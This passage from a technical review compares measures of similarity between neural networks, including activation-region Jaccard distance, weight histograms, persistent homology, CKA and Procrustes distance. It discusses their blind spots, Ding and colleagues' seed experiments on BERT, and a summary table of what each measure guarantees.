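Kutomanov then pairs the neurons of the two layers by solving an assignment problem, and defines the distance between the layers as the average distance between paired neurons. To save time, the method replaces each neuron's record with a short MinHash fingerprint. The fraction of entries in which two fingerprints differ estimates the Jaccard distance between the original records.

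On the four inputs used earlier, network A's x1 neuron is active for (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its x2 neuron is active for (1, 1) and (−1, 1). One input activates both neurons and three activate at least one, so the distance between the neurons is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Network A's distance is 0 from both its swapped twin and its rescaled copies. But its distance from the version that ignores x2 is also 0, because that version differs only in an output weight.

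The method also discards neurons that are always active or never active on the sample, and keeps only one of any group with identical records. An always-active neuron can strongly affect the output, so discarding it can hide real differences. The result also depends on the sample. According to Kutomanov's theory, good coverage of a layer with 512 inputs and 2,048 neurons requires a sample of roughly one to ten million inputs.

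The only experiment compared two networks with 32 hidden neurons each, trained to decide whether a point in a plane lies inside an ellipse. Both were about 99% accurate. The layer distance was 0.156 when calculated exactly and 0.170 with fingerprints, which Kutomanov interprets as relatively high similarity.

However, unrelated layers could score almost as low. If two layers each have 32 neurons with random directions in the plane and no biases, a good pairing leaves paired neurons about 20 degrees apart. The Jaccard distance for that angle is 2 × 20/(180 + 20) = 0.2. This estimate is rough, and trained neurons have biases, but it shows that the measure, like matched distance, needs a control with random layers.

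### Histograms and topological summaries

Other methods discard the order of the neurons by summarising the weights. *Model-invariant weight distribution descriptors for visual exploration of neural networks en masse* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that joins all of a network's weights into one list, cuts the list into 32 stretches of equal length and makes a 32-bin histogram of each. This gives 1,024 numbers however large the network is. The method needs no data and no description of the architecture.

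In a collection of 13,000 image networks, a simple classifier recovered training settings, such as the optimiser and the type of initialisation, far better from the descriptors than from a shortened list of raw weights. But two networks trained on MNIST had similar descriptors even though one was 99.0% accurate and the other 19.6%.

Two networks can have the same weight histogram and compute different functions, because a histogram does not record which neurons a weight connects. If the hidden rows of network A change from (3, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 3) and (1, 0), the layer still contains the same four numbers, but the network now computes a different function, ReLU(3x2) + 2 ReLU(x1). Similar histograms may therefore reflect similar training settings rather than similar behaviour.

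Topological summaries retain some information about the connections. *Neural Persistence* (2018) treats each layer as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as links, and studies how the graph forms as links are added from strongest to weakest. *Characterizing and Measuring the Similarity of Neural Networks with Persistent Homology* (Pérez-Fernández, Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues, 2021) extends this to whole networks. As links are added, separate groups join, and loops and higher-dimensional holes appear and later fill in. Persistent homology records when each feature appears and disappears. The distance between two networks is the distance between simplified versions of these records.

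Pérez-Fernández and colleagues trained fully connected networks on five image and text datasets. In a control experiment, they used five orders of the input features and five seeds for each order. The topological distances between these networks were small, while their Frobenius distances were large. This comparison is weak because they calculated the Frobenius distances without matching the neurons. The topological distances also grew with the width and depth of the networks, so they partly measure size.

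The method ignores input order, so scrambling the input connections of a trained digit classifier leaves the graph's shape and record unchanged, even though the classifier will then fail on ordinary images. The method also ignores activation functions, so it cannot distinguish a ReLU network from a tanh network with the same weights. Functionally identical networks can also receive different records, because rescaling a single neuron can change the order in which links appear, even though the method divides all weights by the largest one.

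### Comparing activations across seeds

The most common alternative to comparing weights is to run both networks on the same inputs and compare their activations. Let A and B now be tables of two layers' activations, with one row for each neuron and one column for each input, after subtracting each neuron's mean. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), in its linear form, is

CKA(A, B) = ‖ABᵀ‖² / (‖AAᵀ‖ ‖BBᵀ‖)

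Each entry of ABᵀ measures how a neuron in one layer varies together with a neuron in the other. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and can compare layers of different widths. The Procrustes distance, the distance left after Procrustes alignment, uses the sum of the singular values of ABᵀ.

With A and B scaled to norm 1, both measures do not depend on neuron order, rotations or the overall scale of a layer, but they do depend on the scale of individual neurons. On the four inputs, CKA between the hidden layers of network A and its copy with a = 0.1 is only 0.20, even though the two networks compute the same function.

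The measures also weight directions differently. CKA's numerator is the sum of the squared singular values, so the largest ones dominate. Suppose a layer's activations have a size of 10 in one direction and 1 in each of 100 others. Deleting those 100 directions removes half of the total variance, but CKA between the original and the reduced layer is 0.995. The squared Procrustes distance is 0.59, on a scale from 0 to 2.

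Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether similarity measures assign small distances to corresponding layers of networks trained from different seeds. For each of five pairs of BERT models that differed in pretraining seed, they compared each layer of one model with every layer of both. A useful measure should, for example, place layer 7 of one model closer to layer 7 of the other than to distant layers of its own model.

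CKA placed the two versions of layer 7 closer together than layer 7 and layers of the same model three or more steps away, such as layers 4 and 10. Procrustes distance did so only for layers four or five steps away. A third measure, PWCCA, which is based on canonical correlations, placed the two versions of layer 7 further apart than layer 7 and any other layer of the same model.

An insensitive measure could also pass this test, so Ding and colleagues deleted information from BERT's last layer, starting with the directions of least variation. They checked how much they had to delete before the resulting distance exceeded the usual distance between seeds. PWCCA reached this point after about 55% of the directions were gone, Procrustes distance after 85% and CKA only after 97%. At these three points, the accuracy of a simple sentiment classifier using the layer as input had fallen from 80%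 to 75%, 70% and 63% respectively, where chance is 50%.

They then tested whether larger distances go with larger differences in behaviour. For each group of networks, they took the most accurate as a reference and calculated the rank correlation between the other networks' distance from it and their difference in accuracy:

| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
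| BERT pretraining seed and layer | Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT pretraining seed and deleted directions | Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed of one BERT model | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-14 training seed | Distorted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

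The high correlations in the first two rows come largely from comparing different layers or damaged layers. The last three rows compare the same layer in networks with different seeds, which is closer to the question of how independently trained networks differ, and there the measures predicted very little. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these cases. The test was also demanding because the activations came from ordinary test data, whereas the accuracies came from unusual inputs.

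All these results depend on the chosen inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) points out that two models may agree on one set of inputs only because those inputs are easy. A match in one layer also doesn't show that later layers match. For example, network A and the version that ignores x2 have identical hidden activations, and thus a CKA of 1, but different outputs.

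Klabunde and colleagues also warn against using such measures on outputs, where the order of the classes matters. A measure that ignores order would rate two classifiers as equivalent even if they consistently assigned different classes. The forgetting experiment compared SVHN outputs using CKA, which ignores order, so comparing them directly might have given a stronger signal.

### What each measure guarantees

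The table includes the main measures from earlier sections. Weight matching is approximate, so *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) treats the cosine after matching as a lower bound on the best achievable cosine.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | Data needed | Networks | What a score of "identical" guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function distance | All symmetries | Example inputs | Any with comparable outputs | Same outputs on those inputs |
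| Matched distance | Neuron order | None with weight matching | Same architecture | Same function |
| Matched distance after normalising weights | Neuron order and scale | None with weight matching | Same ReLU architecture | Same function |
| Path metric after matching | Neuron order and scale | None with weight matching | Same ReLU architecture | Same function if no corresponding weights have opposite signs |
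| Tensor similarity | Neuron order, scale and splitting; overall scale of the output | None | Multiplicative networks | Same function up to a positive factor |
| Activation regions | Neuron order and scale | Sample inputs | Fully connected ReLU layers | Paired neurons are active on the same sample inputs |
| Weight histograms | Most reordering of weights | None | Any | Same histograms, with no guarantee about the function |
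| Persistent homology | Order of neurons and inputs; overall scale | None | Fully connected networks | Same topological record, with no guarantee about the function |
| CKA and normalised Procrustes distance | Neuron order, rotation and overall scale of a layer | Example inputs | Any for CKA; usually equal widths for Procrustes | Same activations on those inputs, up to rotation, shift and scale |
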